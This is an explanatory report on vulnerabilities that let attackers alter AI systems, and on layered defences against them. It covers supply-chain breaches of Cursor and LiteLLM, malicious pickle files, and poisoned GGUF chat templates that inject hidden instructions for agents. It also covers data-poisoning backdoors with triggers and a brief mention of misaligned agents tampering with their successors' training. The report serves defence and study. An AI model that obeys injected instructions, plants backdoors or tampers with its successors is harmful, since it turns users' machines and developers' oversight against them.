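# Vulnerabilities that let attackers alter AI systems, and the layered defences against them

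## What can be attacked in an AI system, and what counts as altering it

An AI system is a trained model together with the data, code, settings and machines used to build and run it. An attacker can try to change the system's behaviour through any of these parts, including the software, the text the model learns from, the numbers that training produces, and the documents the finished system reads while it works. The first known cases of tampering with training data targeted software that learned to recognise computer worms, in 2006, and spam filters, in 2008. Adversarial machine learning, the field that studies attacks on systems that learn from data, produced more than 11,000 papers between 2021 and July 2024, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025).

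A safeguard's value depends on who can access the part it protects and which changes count as alterations.

### From collected text to a working assistant

A coding assistant is a language model that reads a programmer's files and proposes changes to them. When it works as an agent, it also runs commands and edits the files through tools.

A model's developer starts by collecting text, much of it from public web pages and code repositories. Anyone who can publish there can place material in the collection without access to the developer's computers. Some datasets come as lists of web addresses, and Vassilev and colleagues note that an attacker may be able to buy a listed domain and replace its content. But Banerjee and Aarne (2026) point out in *AI Integrity*, a policy report on tampering with advanced models, that outsiders cannot control whether planted text survives the company's filters,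 enters the training set or has the intended effect.

In the next stage, pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text across the whole collection. After each batch, the training program adjusts the weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds. To interfere directly, a person needs access to the training code, stored data or filters on the developer's machines. An employee may already have that access, while an outsider has to steal a password or compromise a supplier. The filters matter because an intruder who replaces a good filter with a poor one lets in poisoned text from any source.

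Post-training is shorter than pretraining and turns the pretrained model into an assistant. The developer trains the model on example answers and on human judgements of which answers are better. Most of this data is private, so an attacker generally needs inside access to change it. But a company that trains on its users' ratings gives each user a small influence on the model, and a company that buys data from contractors depends on the contractors' honesty and security. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies also vet post-training data less strictly than data from the public web.

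The finished weights are then stored as files. Anyone with permission to write to that storage can edit them or replace them with a different model, which Banerjee and Aarne call a model swap. If the developer publishes the weights, anybody can modify a copy and offer it to others. Engineers also often compress a model by storing each number less precisely, so that it runs on cheaper hardware. In *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, Smith and Ingram (2025) count that conversion as another place where an attacker can interfere.

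Serving software loads the weights, adds the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt) and carries requests and answers between the model and the programmer's editor. An attacker at this stage needs access to the operator or to a company the operator relies on. In an October 2026 incident, an attacker reached Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, through Fireworks AI, a company that ran models for it. Cursor had issued Fireworks an access key, which Fireworks exposed and the attacker obtained, according to *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026). The key gave read-only access to a shared store of records, but those records contained other credentials, which the attacker used to reach some of Cursor's internal services. On 29 October the attacker put modified copies of the extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, on the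 server from which Cursor's users download extensions.

The copies stayed there for about 11 hours, and at most 5,000 users may have received one. *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the modified extension surveyed the user's computer and tried to open a hidden channel for remote login. Errors in the malicious code and a lack of administrator rights limited the login attempt on most machines. Anthropic's own systems and its official release were unaffected. The attacker changed the program people used to reach the model without altering the model itself.

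The files that the assistant reads while working, such as source code, documentation and web pages, come last in the chain. Anyone who can write to one of them can add text to the model's input without any access to the developer or the operator. Vassilev and colleagues attribute this weakness to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) summarises another case from October 2026, in which a text file in a Downloads folder was meant to make Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, install a malicious package. The security company Forever Security described the case.

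Smith and Ingram, of Sandia National Laboratories, divide the same targets by component: models, data, software, the run-time environment that fits a model to particular hardware, and the hardware itself. They argue that an attacker with ordinary access to the computers will often find it more practical to use that access to attack the AI part than to use the mathematical methods that dominate academic work. The Cursor incident fits their view, since the attacker needed stolen credentials but no knowledge of how the model worked.

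### Vulnerability, attack surface and integrity

A vulnerability is a weakness that someone can use to make a system do what its owner did not authorise. NIST's glossary of security terms includes weak procedures and internal controls as well as flaws in the system itself, so a forgotten contractor account and a programming error both count. The attack surface is all the points where an attacker can influence a system. NIST's definition also includes the points where an attacker can extract data.

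Security specialists classify possible damage as a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. *Identifying and Protecting Assets Against Ransomware and Other Destructive Events* (Cawthra, Ekstrom and colleagues, 2020) describes confidentiality as upholding the authorised limits on who may see information, and integrity as guarding against its improper modification or destruction. Availability means that the system works when people need it. Stealing a copy of the coding assistant's weights breaches confidentiality, planting a behaviour in them breaches integrity, and overwhelming the servers with traffic breaches availability.

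Banerjee and Aarne argue that, of these, integrity has received too little attention. Outages cost a company money at once, so companies work to prevent them. The research organisation RAND has published a framework for protecting weights against theft, but integrity has no equivalent. A failure of one kind can also lead to another. At Cursor, a read-only key exposed credentials that led to write access.

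NIST's glossary lists more than twenty definitions of *integrity*, most of them about data, which causes problems when they are applied to AI. *Data integrity* means that nobody has altered data without authorisation, whether in storage, in processing or in transit. *System integrity* means that a system performs its intended function unimpaired and free from unauthorised manipulation, whether intentional or accidental. If a developer unknowingly trains the assistant on poisoned text and then guards the resulting file perfectly, the file has data integrity because its numbers haven't changed since training, but the assistant lacks system integrity. A checksum, a short value that changes whenever the file does, would confirm that the file is intact but would not detect the poisoning.

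Banerjee and Aarne define the integrity of an AI system as freedom from "secret or unauthorized modifications" that could compromise its outputs or behaviour. The word "secret" is an important addition to the usual definition because it covers hidden changes even when they are authorized.

### Why a learned behaviour is harder to find than a line of code

After the Cursor incident, researchers at Phorion and OpenSourceMalware found malicious code added to the beginning of one file in the modified extension. Someone who knows the programming language can read such code, work out what it does and delete it.

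A model contains no such line. Its behaviour comes from training, in a very large number of small steps. In simplified form, each step replaces the weights w with

w − ηg

where g, the gradient, is the direction in which the model's error on the current batch of text rises fastest, and η is a small number that sets the length of the step. The gradient has one entry for each weight. A single document in the batch can therefore shift billions of numbers slightly, and later batches shift the same numbers again. By the end, whatever the document taught the model exists only as part of a sum, and no weight records which documents shaped it. Banerjee and Aarne draw the consequence for defenders: a security tool can flag a modification to code, whereas poisoned data becomes part of what the model has learned and is hard to uncover there.

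The difference is one of degree. Someone still has to read the code to find a malicious change, and the modified extension was available for most of a working day. Researchers can also examine a model by testing its behaviour or analysing its internal activity, with uneven success. Vassilev and colleagues observe that parts of modern cryptography have formal proofs of security under stated conditions, but that no comparable proofs exist for widely used learning algorithms. Most AI defences are therefore judged by whether they have worked against the attacks people have tried, and a new attack can defeat them.

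### The NIST taxonomy

Vassilev and colleagues first separate predictive systems, which assign labels or make forecasts, from generative ones, which produce text, images or other content. The coding assistant is generative. They then classify an attack by the stage at which it happens and by the attacker's goal, access and knowledge.

The stage of an attack is either training, which includes any later fine-tuning (further training on new examples), or deployment. The attacker's goal may be to break down the system's availability, to violate its integrity by making it work against its intended purpose and in the attacker's favour, or to compromise privacy, which here includes stealing the model's weights. For generative systems, the taxonomy adds the goal of enabling misuse, in which someone gets around restrictions the owner has placed on the system's use.

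Attackers can have four kinds of access to an AI system. They may control some of the training data, the model's weights, or resources such as documents that the model processes in use, or they may only be able to send the model requests. Their knowledge of the system also varies. In white-box attacks the attacker knows everything about the system, in black-box attacks the attacker knows little or nothing, and gray-box attacks fall in between. White-box conditions are hard for an attacker to meet, and researchers use them mainly to test how a defence holds up in the worst case.

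Suppose an attacker plants text in a public repository so that a coding assistant will later write insecure code. This is an attack on integrity at the training stage, carried out through control of training data and usually with little knowledge of the system. If the attacker instead hides instructions in a project's documentation, the goal is the same, but the attack happens at deployment and requires control of a resource. A user who persuades the assistant to write malicious software is aiming for misuse and needs only to send requests. Categories overlap because one technique can serve several goals. For example, hijacking a model through text in a document appears in the taxonomy under availability, integrity and privacy. Some attacks also need more than one kind of access. A backdoor in a predictive system usually requires control over the training data, to plant the behaviour, and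 over the later input, to trigger it.

The taxonomy excludes attacks on the underlying platform, which it leaves to ordinary cybersecurity. On that reading, it does not cover the Cursor attack, even though the attacker altered the assistant from its users' point of view. A recital of the EU's AI Act is broader and lists the underlying infrastructure as a target alongside training data and trained models. Defenders need this broader scope because an attacker who wants insecure code in a victim's product can exploit weaknesses in either the AI or the platform beneath it.

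### Sabotage, subversion and the likely attackers

Banerjee and Aarne divide integrity attacks by their effect on the model. Sabotage makes the model less capable, less reliable or more expensive to run. Subversion makes it serve the attacker, whether through a consistent political bias, a backdoor that acts only under a particular condition, or a secret loyalty that advances one party's interests everywhere. A sabotaged coding assistant writes worse code for everyone, while a subverted one might write good code for almost everyone but leave a vulnerability in a chosen victim's software.

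They expect sabotage to be easier to notice, because developers measure performance routinely. Banerjee was less sure in an earlier essay, because an attack may lower performance in real use without lowering test scores, and even a visible drop can be hard to trace to its cause. The essay's example is Stuxnet, the malicious program that destroyed Iranian centrifuges by changing their operating settings while the operators saw normal readings. The boundary between sabotage and subversion is also unclear. Banerjee and Aarne describe a hypothetical military drone that works normally until it detects a certain marking and then fails to engage. They class this as a backdoor, and so as subversion, though to the drone's owner it would look like a breakdown.

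Their list of likely attackers has states at the top. A state has money, trained teams and knowledge of unpublished software flaws, and is restrained mostly by the diplomatic consequences of exposure. Insiders are on the list as moderately likely attackers. These are employees with legitimate access whom a foreign service has recruited, or who act from conviction or a grievance. Terrorist organisations are also listed as moderately likely to try, but less likely to succeed because they have the means only for crude poisoning of public data. The list also includes AI agents whose goals have diverged from what their developers intended. An agent that helps to build its successor may have direct access to the successor's training code and data.

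Executives are difficult insiders to guard against. An engineer who secretly changes a training set breaks a rule, but a chief executive may be able to override that rule, give a plausible business reason for unusual access, and influence whoever reviews the decision.

Banerjee and Aarne leave criminals off the list because tampering with a model is difficult and pays poorly compared with ransom or data theft. That reasoning is sound for weights and training data but weaker for the software around the model, where a hidden login on a programmer's computer is useful to any thief and takes no machine learning expertise to install.

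### Hard cases

An owner who fine-tunes a model can change every weight without compromising its integrity, because the owner is entitled to make the change. Whether a change counts as tampering therefore depends partly on who the owner is. Suppose someone downloads published weights and trains the safeguards out of the copy. The copy works as that person intends, and Vassilev and colleagues treat the removal of safeguards as misuse. For a stranger who later downloads the copy believing it is the original, the model has been tampered with.

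Whether a change is hidden matters as well as whether it is authorised. If executives train a model to be loyal to them and hide this from customers, a definition based only on authorisation may not cover the case. Banerjee and Aarne's definition covers it by including the word "secret". Article 15 of the AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance, fits the case poorly because an executive is hardly a third party.

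Jailbreaking a model, or talking it out of a refusal, changes no file, and the effect normally ends with the conversation. The wording of the AI Act could still cover this, because the user has altered the system's output by exploiting a weakness. NIST's taxonomy classes it as misuse, which is more useful because it separates two kinds of victim. In a jailbreak, the user gets what they asked for and the owner's restriction fails, whereas in an integrity attack the system works against someone who relies on it. Vassilev and colleagues do count the same method as an integrity violation when a user persuades a company's agent to run unauthorised commands on the company's database.

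Public text can also change a model without anyone intending it. According to Banerjee, the training data for xAI's Grok 4 included posts from X, where jailbreaks by a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator were plentiful, and afterwards a very short prompt was enough to remove the model's safeguards. Banerjee knew of no evidence that Pliny had set out to poison the data. The later report by Banerjee and Aarne describes a similar episode, involving the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 and public code repositories, as a successful attack. That description may rest on newer evidence, but the source cited for it is an article that Pliny co-wrote. Together, the two accounts support the claim that public text has changed released models, but they don't establish how much of the effect anyone planned.

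Intent makes little difference to the people who depend on the system, and NIST's definition of system integrity includes accidental manipulation. Authorising a training run is also different from authorising its result. In the Grok case, xAI chose to train on the posts, but presumably nobody there chose the behaviour that followed. Still, it would be odd to call every mistake a model makes a loss of integrity. An accident counts here when it leaves something that another person can use against the owner's wishes, which makes it a vulnerability regardless of who caused it.

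Stealing a copy of a model does not alter the original. Banerjee uses this distinction to argue that guarding weights against theft is not enough, because even a perfectly guarded model may already have been tampered with. Theft still makes later alteration easier because, as Vassilev and colleagues note, an attacker who has the weights can mount stronger attacks that require inside knowledge of the model.

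### Embedded defences

An embedded defence is a safeguard built into the data pipeline, the model or the running system, rather than one that only guards the surrounding network. A firewall keeps outsiders off the developer's machines, but it doesn't stop the developer's own software from collecting poisoned text, or a programmer from asking the assistant to open a malicious file.

Banerjee and Aarne group the defences into infrastructure security, data auditing, model auditing and AI control. Infrastructure security is only partly embedded, because it includes ordinary limits on who may log in as well as checks on the weights themselves. AI control restricts and monitors a model's actions in case the model is already compromised. The table combines these defences with the precautions for outside software that Smith and Ingram recommend and the safety training that Vassilev and colleagues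 describe.

| Route | Access the attacker needs | Defence meant to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Public text for pretraining | Ability to publish online | Data filters; records of provenance |
| Post-training data | A job, a contract or a break-in | Approval of changes by several people; tamper-resistant storage; checks on suppliers |
| Stored weights | Permission to write to storage or deploy a model | Signed copies; regular comparison with a reference checksum |
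| Outside model files, libraries and extensions | Control of a supplier or its distribution channel | Signatures; safe loading; trials in isolation |
| Files that the assistant reads | Ability to write to something it will open | Narrow permissions; isolation; monitoring of actions |
| A user's own requests | Ability to send requests | Safety training; monitoring |
| Hidden behaviour already in the model | Any route into training or the weights | Behavioural tests; analysis of the weights; AI control |

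Banerjee and Aarne consider all four groups underdeveloped. Many of the infrastructure measures also slow engineers down, which Banerjee and Aarne think keeps companies from adopting them.

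## Flaws in the software that loads, trains and serves models

A trained model usually reaches its users as a file. Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, had about 3.27 million public model repositories in November 2026. Anyone can download a model from the site and run it with a free library. Some model files can run a program on the user's computer as soon as the user opens them. The libraries that open, train and serve models also have flaws, and depend on many other packages that an attacker may take over. An attacker can exploit all of these weaknesses without access to the model's training.

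### Why opening a model file can run code

A program holds a model in memory as a set of linked objects, such as layers, settings and large arrays of numbers. To save the model, the program converts these objects into a single sequence of bytes, a step called serialisation. In deserialisation, a program reads the bytes and rebuilds the objects.

Python, the language most AI developers use, has a built-in format called pickle for saving objects, such as models, to a file. Python's official documentation warns that pickle "is not secure", because an attacker can construct a file that runs code of their choice when someone loads it.

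Pickle is dangerous because it is flexible. A Python object can be of any type, including one defined by the programmer, so the loader needs instructions for rebuilding it. As the software company Synopsys explains, a pickle file therefore contains these instructions as well as the data. In a legitimate file, the instructions create empty arrays and fill them with weights. A malicious file can use the same mechanism to start another program, which runs with all the permissions of the person who opened the file. The program runs before anyone has queried the model, and the model may work normally afterwards.

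Attackers have exploited this weakness for years. Smith and Ingram report that researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face in early 2024, and that models exploiting the same weakness were still appearing there a year later. They attribute this to a limited choice of other formats and a community that cares more about performance than security. The limited choice of formats is the weaker explanation, since Hugging Face had released a safer format well before then.

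### Safetensors and restricted loaders

Safetensors is a file format for model weights that contains no instructions for the loader to follow. Each file begins with a plain list of the arrays it contains, with the name, shape and position of each, and the rest is numbers. The code that assembles those numbers into a working model comes from a library the user has already installed. Hugging Face created the format so that people could share weights without the risk of running a stranger's code, according to its *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), the April announcement that an industry foundation would host the project. The protection covers only the weights file. A repository can also contain Python scripts, and a user who agrees to run those is trusting their author completely.

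Many older models exist only as pickle files. PyTorch, a widely used library for building and training models, offers a restricted loader for these files. It still follows instructions in the file, but only those on a short list, which is enough to rebuild arrays of numbers.

In April 2025 a researcher disclosed that a malicious file could run code in PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier even with the restricted loader switched on, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database. The flaw, rated 9.3 out of 10 for severity in the entry, was fixed in PyTorch 2.6.0. The researcher pointed out in OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* that PyTorch's documentation had treated the restricted loader as safe, so the flaw exposed people who had taken the recommended precaution.

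A second flaw in the same loader became public in January 2026. It allowed a malicious file to corrupt the computer's memory and potentially run code, according to Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026), and PyTorch fixed it in version 2.10.0. Three days after publication, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recorded no known exploitation in an assessment that GCVE's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) reproduces. Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* listed the PyTorch packages in two releases of the Debian operating system as vulnerable. One of those packages was version 2.6.0, which had fixed the first flaw.

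Supporting old files also causes problems in Keras, another library for building models. Developers can include small custom functions in a Keras model file, and these can run code when the file is loaded. Later versions have a safe mode that blocks this, but Smith and Ingram point out that Keras would still load files from older versions without this protection, so even users with up-to-date software could be attacked.

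A restricted loader still runs instructions that a stranger wrote, so it is safe only if no combination of the permitted instructions can do harm. A safetensors loader could still have a bug in the code that reads the list of arrays, but there is far less room for error. Where a model is available in both pickle and safetensors formats, safetensors is the better choice. Where only a pickle file exists, Smith and Ingram's advice to enforce safe loading and to test the model in an isolated environment first still applies, because isolation limits the damage if the loader fails again.

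### Chat templates

Before a language model can reply, the serving software has to combine the system prompt, the earlier messages and the new one into a single text that marks who wrote each part and where the reply should begin. Models learn different markers during post-training, so developers supply a small script, called a chat template, with each model. Düzgün (2026) explains in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* that the software running the model passes the whole conversation through this script before every reply.

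In GGUF, a common format for models that people run on their own computers, the template is stored in the model file next to the weights. Models in safetensors format have the same kind of script in a separate file, so choosing safetensors does not protect against a malicious template.

The popular programs for running GGUF models execute the template in a restricted engine that gives it no access to the operating system. An attacker can still do harm from inside that engine, because the template writes text that the model reads, and a poisoned template adds the attacker's instructions to that text. The added instructions appear where the operator's instructions normally go, and the user doesn't see them because the chat window shows only the user's messages and the model's replies. If the model is an agent with permission to run commands, it may carry out the attacker's instructions.

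A model with an altered template can behave differently from the original even when its weights are identical. But a template, unlike a learned behaviour, is a short, readable text that anyone can open before using the model and compare with the version the original developer published.

Researchers had demonstrated the method before criminals used it. Düzgün credits Pillar Security with showing in July 2025 that instructions could be hidden in GGUF templates. In 2026, Fogel and colleagues tested the attack on 18 models and four programs for running them. Their tests included templates that stayed inactive until a particular phrase appeared, and templates that took over an agent's use of its tools.

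### The Malspark scan

On 26 November 2026 Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face for poisoned templates and hidden programs. The scan found five malicious models, all in GGUF format, which had been downloaded a total of 2,428 times by the following day. Düzgün attributes the models to two attackers.

One of the attackers had uploaded models whose templates responded to a phrase in the user's message by inserting a false instruction for an agent to download and run a script. The other had published two "uncensored" models, which are models altered so that they no longer refuse requests, and had appended to each file a program for controlling Windows computers remotely. Software that runs GGUF models reads only the parts of the file that the header lists and ignores anything after them, so the addition had no effect on the model and produced no warning. The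 safetensors loader rejects a file with such an addition, because the arrays in its list must fill the file exactly. On the day of the scan, this attacker rewrote both templates so that the model would output a request for the user to run a command that started the hidden program.

Five repositories in 3.27 million is about 1.5 per million, which suggests this kind of attack was rare on Hugging Face at the time. However, Malspark is one researcher's project, and the same person wrote the detection tool, ran the scan and judged the results. Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people, so fewer than 2,428 users may have received the files, and nobody knows how many of them ran the command. The 3.27 million also covers all public repositories, including those without GGUF files.

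A scan of this kind can find a suspicious template or an unexpected block of data, but not a backdoor in the weights, because the file would look normal. It also doesn't cover private repositories, other websites, or malicious models that Hugging Face or their authors removed before 26 November. A template that only told a model to recommend a particular product or leave out a security check might look much like the customised templates that honest developers write. A template can also change long after people have judged a model harmless, as the "uncensored" models show. A user who downloaded one of them early received the hidden program without the instruction to start it.

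Düzgün's tool can rebuild a clean GGUF file without changing the weights. Users can also replace a template with the original developer's, although unofficial variants, such as uncensored models, may have no trustworthy original.

### The LiteLLM compromises

Besides model files, a typical AI application depends on dozens or hundreds of software packages that other people maintain. Most Python programmers install these from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public collection that anybody can upload to. In late 2022, an attacker uploaded a package with the same name as a component of PyTorch's test versions. Smith and Ingram describe how the standard installation program installed the attacker's copy instead of the real one, and how that copy collected usernames, settings and personal files from the computers that installed it.

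Attackers can reach more people by taking over a package that is already popular. They did this twice in 2026 to LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that companies place between their applications and the models of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. It gives programmers one interface to all the models and lets the company set budgets and keep logs. Cornelißen (2026) observes in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* that the gateway also holds the most valuable keys of an AI installation.

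#### March 2026

The first malicious versions of LiteLLM appeared on PyPI on 24 March. Infosecurity Magazine's *TeamPCP Expands Supply Chain Campaign With LiteLLM PyPI Compromise* put the package's downloads at more than 95 million a month and linked the attack to a criminal group called TeamPCP. The malware collected passwords and access keys, tried to spread through the victim's server cluster, and installed a persistent backdoor.

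PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the attack to an access token, a string of characters that works like a password for programs. The token had leaked through an earlier compromise involving Trivy, a tool that scans software for vulnerabilities. Users sent PyPI 13 reports about the package, the first 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload. PyPI blocked the package 2 hours and 32 minutes after the upload, by which time the malicious versions had more than 119,000 downloads.

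PyPI used that number to estimate what share of installations always fetch the newest version. LiteLLM normally has 15 to 20 million installations a week, or roughly 1,700 a minute. The malicious versions were downloaded about 119,000 times in 152 minutes, or about 780 times a minute, a little under half the usual rate. PyPI's own estimate of 40 to 50 per cent assumes that the rate that day was typical, but it gives a fair idea of how many systems take in new code without anyone deciding to.

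Download counts are a poor measure of the number of victims, because automated systems may download a package again each time they build a program. *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (Markovic, 2026) reports better evidence from August, when the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of data stolen in the attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce. *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) adds that the malicious releases may have exposed credentials from hundreds of thousands of automated build systems. Australian police have since charged two men they allege are members of TeamPCP.

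#### October 2026

The second compromise began in May, when a LiteLLM developer mistakenly published a configuration file containing the master key to an internal platform for running AI agents. The company quickly noticed, removed the file and marked the exposed keys for cancellation, but never cancelled the master key, according to its own account of the attack, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026).

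On 10 October an attacker used the key to enter the platform. The agents there needed access to GitHub, where LiteLLM keeps its code, to propose changes. The company had given them a token belonging to the owner of its GitHub organisation instead of a limited account. The attacker stole this token and used it to gain control of every LiteLLM repository. Over the following days the attacker also stole two engineers' tokens and searched other internal systems for more keys, mainly ones that give paid access to AI models.

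LiteLLM required a small group to approve any change to its release process, and the attacker's first attempt to change it failed without that approval. The attacker then used the owner's token to switch off this protection and pointed the process at malicious code. A release also normally needed approval from a special account tied to a physical device in the company's office. LiteLLM had relaxed that rule the same week to publish fixes faster, so any two engineers could start and approve a release, and the attacker had tokens for two. Wang notes that even if LiteLLM had kept the stricter rule, the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove it too.

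The malicious version, 1.107.0, appeared on PyPI at 11:39 UTC on 21 October. The company learned of it shortly before 13:00, and the package was frozen at 13:23. LiteLLM also distributes its software as Docker images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run. These stayed available until 14:20 because the company first had to wake the people who had access to them. The company then removed all but one member from its GitHub organisation and began cancelling all its keys, because it assumed the attacker had copied everything.

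According to Cornelißen's summary of an analysis by the security company SafeDep, the package stole login keys for servers and the main cloud services, passwords saved in browsers, tokens for AI programming tools, and the keys to AI models in LiteLLM's own database. *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026) analyses how the package used Python's start-up mechanism to run whenever any Python program started, even one unrelated to LiteLLM. Removing the package was therefore not enough, and LiteLLM told affected users to change every password and key the computer could reach.

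*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that Wiz, a Google-owned security company, counted about 49,000 downloads. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models stolen Amazon cloud accounts could use. Criminals use such accounts to run models at the victim's expense. By 26 October no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach through the package, though many may not have known yet or preferred not to say.

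#### What would have stopped the malicious packages

After the March attack, PyPI recommended that developers use lock files, which record the exact version and checksum of each package and so prevent new releases from being installed automatically. It also recommended waiting a set period, such as three days, before installing any new version. Either measure would have protected most users in both attacks, since PyPI carried the malicious versions for less than three hours each time.

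Waiting to install a new version also delays any security fixes it contains. On 14 October, a week before the second attack, Fadilpašić (2026), in *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway*, reported vulnerabilities in LiteLLM that users needed to patch immediately. A strict three-day wait would have delayed the patch and left them exposed. PyPI suggests combining the waiting period with a tool that looks for known vulnerabilities, and some update tools already let security fixes through at once. If everyone waited, attacks might also take longer to discover. Users raised the alarm in March, and if nobody installs a package for three days, researchers who inspect new uploads have to find the problem without them.

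PyPI also advised maintainers to replace long-lived publishing tokens with Trusted Publishers, a system that gives a project's release process a new, short-lived token for each release. LiteLLM adopted it after March. It protects against attacks like the first, which relied on a leaked token. In October, however, the attacker controlled the release process itself, and Cornelißen reports that LiteLLM's official pipeline built and signed the malicious version. Checking where the package came from would therefore not have revealed the attack. Signatures on model weights have the same limitation.

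### Flaws in training and serving software

In the LiteLLM attacks, criminals put malicious code into a package. Criminals can also exploit programmers' mistakes. *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, by Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues at the security company Trend Micro, gives the most comprehensive count of vulnerabilities in AI systems. The researchers searched a database of 330,239 publicly recorded vulnerabilities and found 6,086 that affected AI systems between 2018 and 2025. Of these, 2,130 became public in 2025, 34.6 per cent more than in 2024, while the number of recorded vulnerabilities of all kinds grew by 17.9 per cent.

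About half of the 6,086 concern graphics processors, other hardware and the software that controls them. These are typically memory-handling errors, which can let a program escape the compartment meant to isolate it. That matters most where several customers share a machine. But people also use graphics processors for games and design work, so many of these flaws would exist without AI. Excluding this category leaves 2,959.

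Girnus and colleagues could sort only 664 of the vulnerabilities by type of error. The table gives the types that matter most here.

| Type of flaw | What goes wrong | Number among the 664 | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code injection | The program runs a user's input as code | 45 | Keep input and code separate |
| Unsafe deserialisation | The program follows instructions in a file or message while loading it | 38 | Formats without instructions; restricted loading |
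| Command injection (two related categories) | The program builds a user's input into a command for the operating system | 35 and 24 | A fixed list of permitted commands |
| Missing authorisation | The program carries out a request without checking whether the sender may make it | 28 | A check on every request |

Unsafe deserialisation is especially common in libraries for building models, because they constantly load files that other people made. Besides the two PyTorch flaws, Girnus and colleagues mention flaws of this kind, with a severity of 9.8 out of 10, in HunyuanVideo and HunyuanDiT, two generative models from the Chinese company Tencent. Injection is more common in tools that connect language models to other programs. More than 60 per cent of the flaws in MCP servers, which give models access to outside tools and data, are injection flaws. The database contained 95 MCP flaws from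 2025 and almost none from earlier years.

An exposed interface is a different kind of weakness because it usually results from how someone set up the software. A team may install a model server without a password for its own use on a trusted network, then later connect the machine to the internet. Anyone who finds the address can then use the server, and may be able to change its settings. Authentication, which establishes who is making a request, prevents this only if the password or key stays secret. LiteLLM's agent platform required a key, but the key had been public since May. Girnus and colleagues found many AI servers open to the internet, often with outdated software and inadequate controls. An old flaw is much more dangerous on a server open to the internet than on one that only employees can reach.

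These counts reflect where people have looked more than how safe each product is. In 2021 the number of recorded AI vulnerabilities nearly tripled, mostly because Google had audited its own library, TensorFlow. Trend Micro, which sells protection against these vulnerabilities, used keywords and a language model to decide which ones concerned AI. The ranking by type is less reliable than the total, since it covers only 11 per cent of the cases. The ranking is still good evidence that AI software suffers from familiar mistakes, for which remedies have existed for decades.

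### From control of a machine to control of a model's behaviour

An attacker who can write files on the machine that serves a model can usually change how the model behaves. The simplest way is to edit the system prompt or the chat template, which requires only a text editor and takes effect with the next request. If a separate filter checks the model's answers, the attacker can switch it off or loosen its settings. Replacing the weights takes more preparation, because the substitute must be good enough that users do not notice the change. Smith and Ingram also describe cruder attacks, such as slowing the system down or flooding its operators with false alarms until they stop trusting it.

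If an attacker alters the data or filters on a training machine, the effect appears only after the next training run, but it's harder to undo than an edited prompt. Reinstalling the serving software restores the original prompt, whereas a model trained on altered data keeps what it learned until the developer retrains or replaces it.

An attacker who controls a gateway gains some of the same power without any access to the model. A gateway such as LiteLLM handles every request and reply, so a malicious version could add a sentence to each prompt, send requests to a different model or change the replies. The October attacker controlled LiteLLM's code for 11 days and used it to steal keys.

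Most of the known intrusions follow this pattern. The attackers behind both LiteLLM compromises and the false PyTorch component wanted credentials or other private data, and the modified extension in the Cursor incident tried to open a remote login. Even the poisoned templates that Düzgün found, which did change a model's behaviour, were a means of getting ordinary malware onto a computer.

Stolen credentials can still lead to altered models, because the same cloud accounts often hold a company's weights and training data. Tampering is also harder to notice than unauthorised use, since criminals who run models on a company's account add to its bill, but a sentence added to its system prompt may go unnoticed. The lack of known tampering cases is therefore only weak evidence that nobody has tried.

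## Poisoned training data

Data poisoning means placing material in training data to change what a model learns. An attacker may be able to do this without controlling any of the developer's files, accounts or machines, by publishing text that the developer later collects. Some attackers may want to make the model worse or tilt its opinions, but most recent experiments concern backdoors, which stay inactive until a particular condition, the trigger, appears. Ordinary testing is therefore unlikely to reveal them.

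### Who can reach the data

A pretraining collection contains billions or trillions of tokens, which are words or parts of words. Outsiders can try to add text to it but cannot tell what will get past the filters. Banerjee adds that poison planted at this stage must survive all later training, which gives the developer several chances to train it out.

Post-training data is much smaller than pre-training data, and to poison it an attacker usually needs inside access or influence over a public dataset that the developer will use. Banerjee and Aarne point out that an insider's attack may be more likely to work, because an insider can study the company's filters and prepare material that passes them.

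The volume of pretraining data used to look like a defence against poisoning. In earlier experiments, researchers assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the text, such as 0.1 per cent. Poisoning would then get harder as models grew, because larger models train on more text.

### A near-constant number of documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested the assumption directly in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (weights). They trained every size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule of thumb for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount.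 In each of these eight set-ups, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data, and they ran each combination three times from different random starting points.

The planted behaviour was harmless. When the trigger appeared, the model was supposed to write gibberish. The researchers chose it because they could measure it during pretraining, before anyone had turned the model into an assistant. Their measure was perplexity, which for a text of N tokens is

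exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ)

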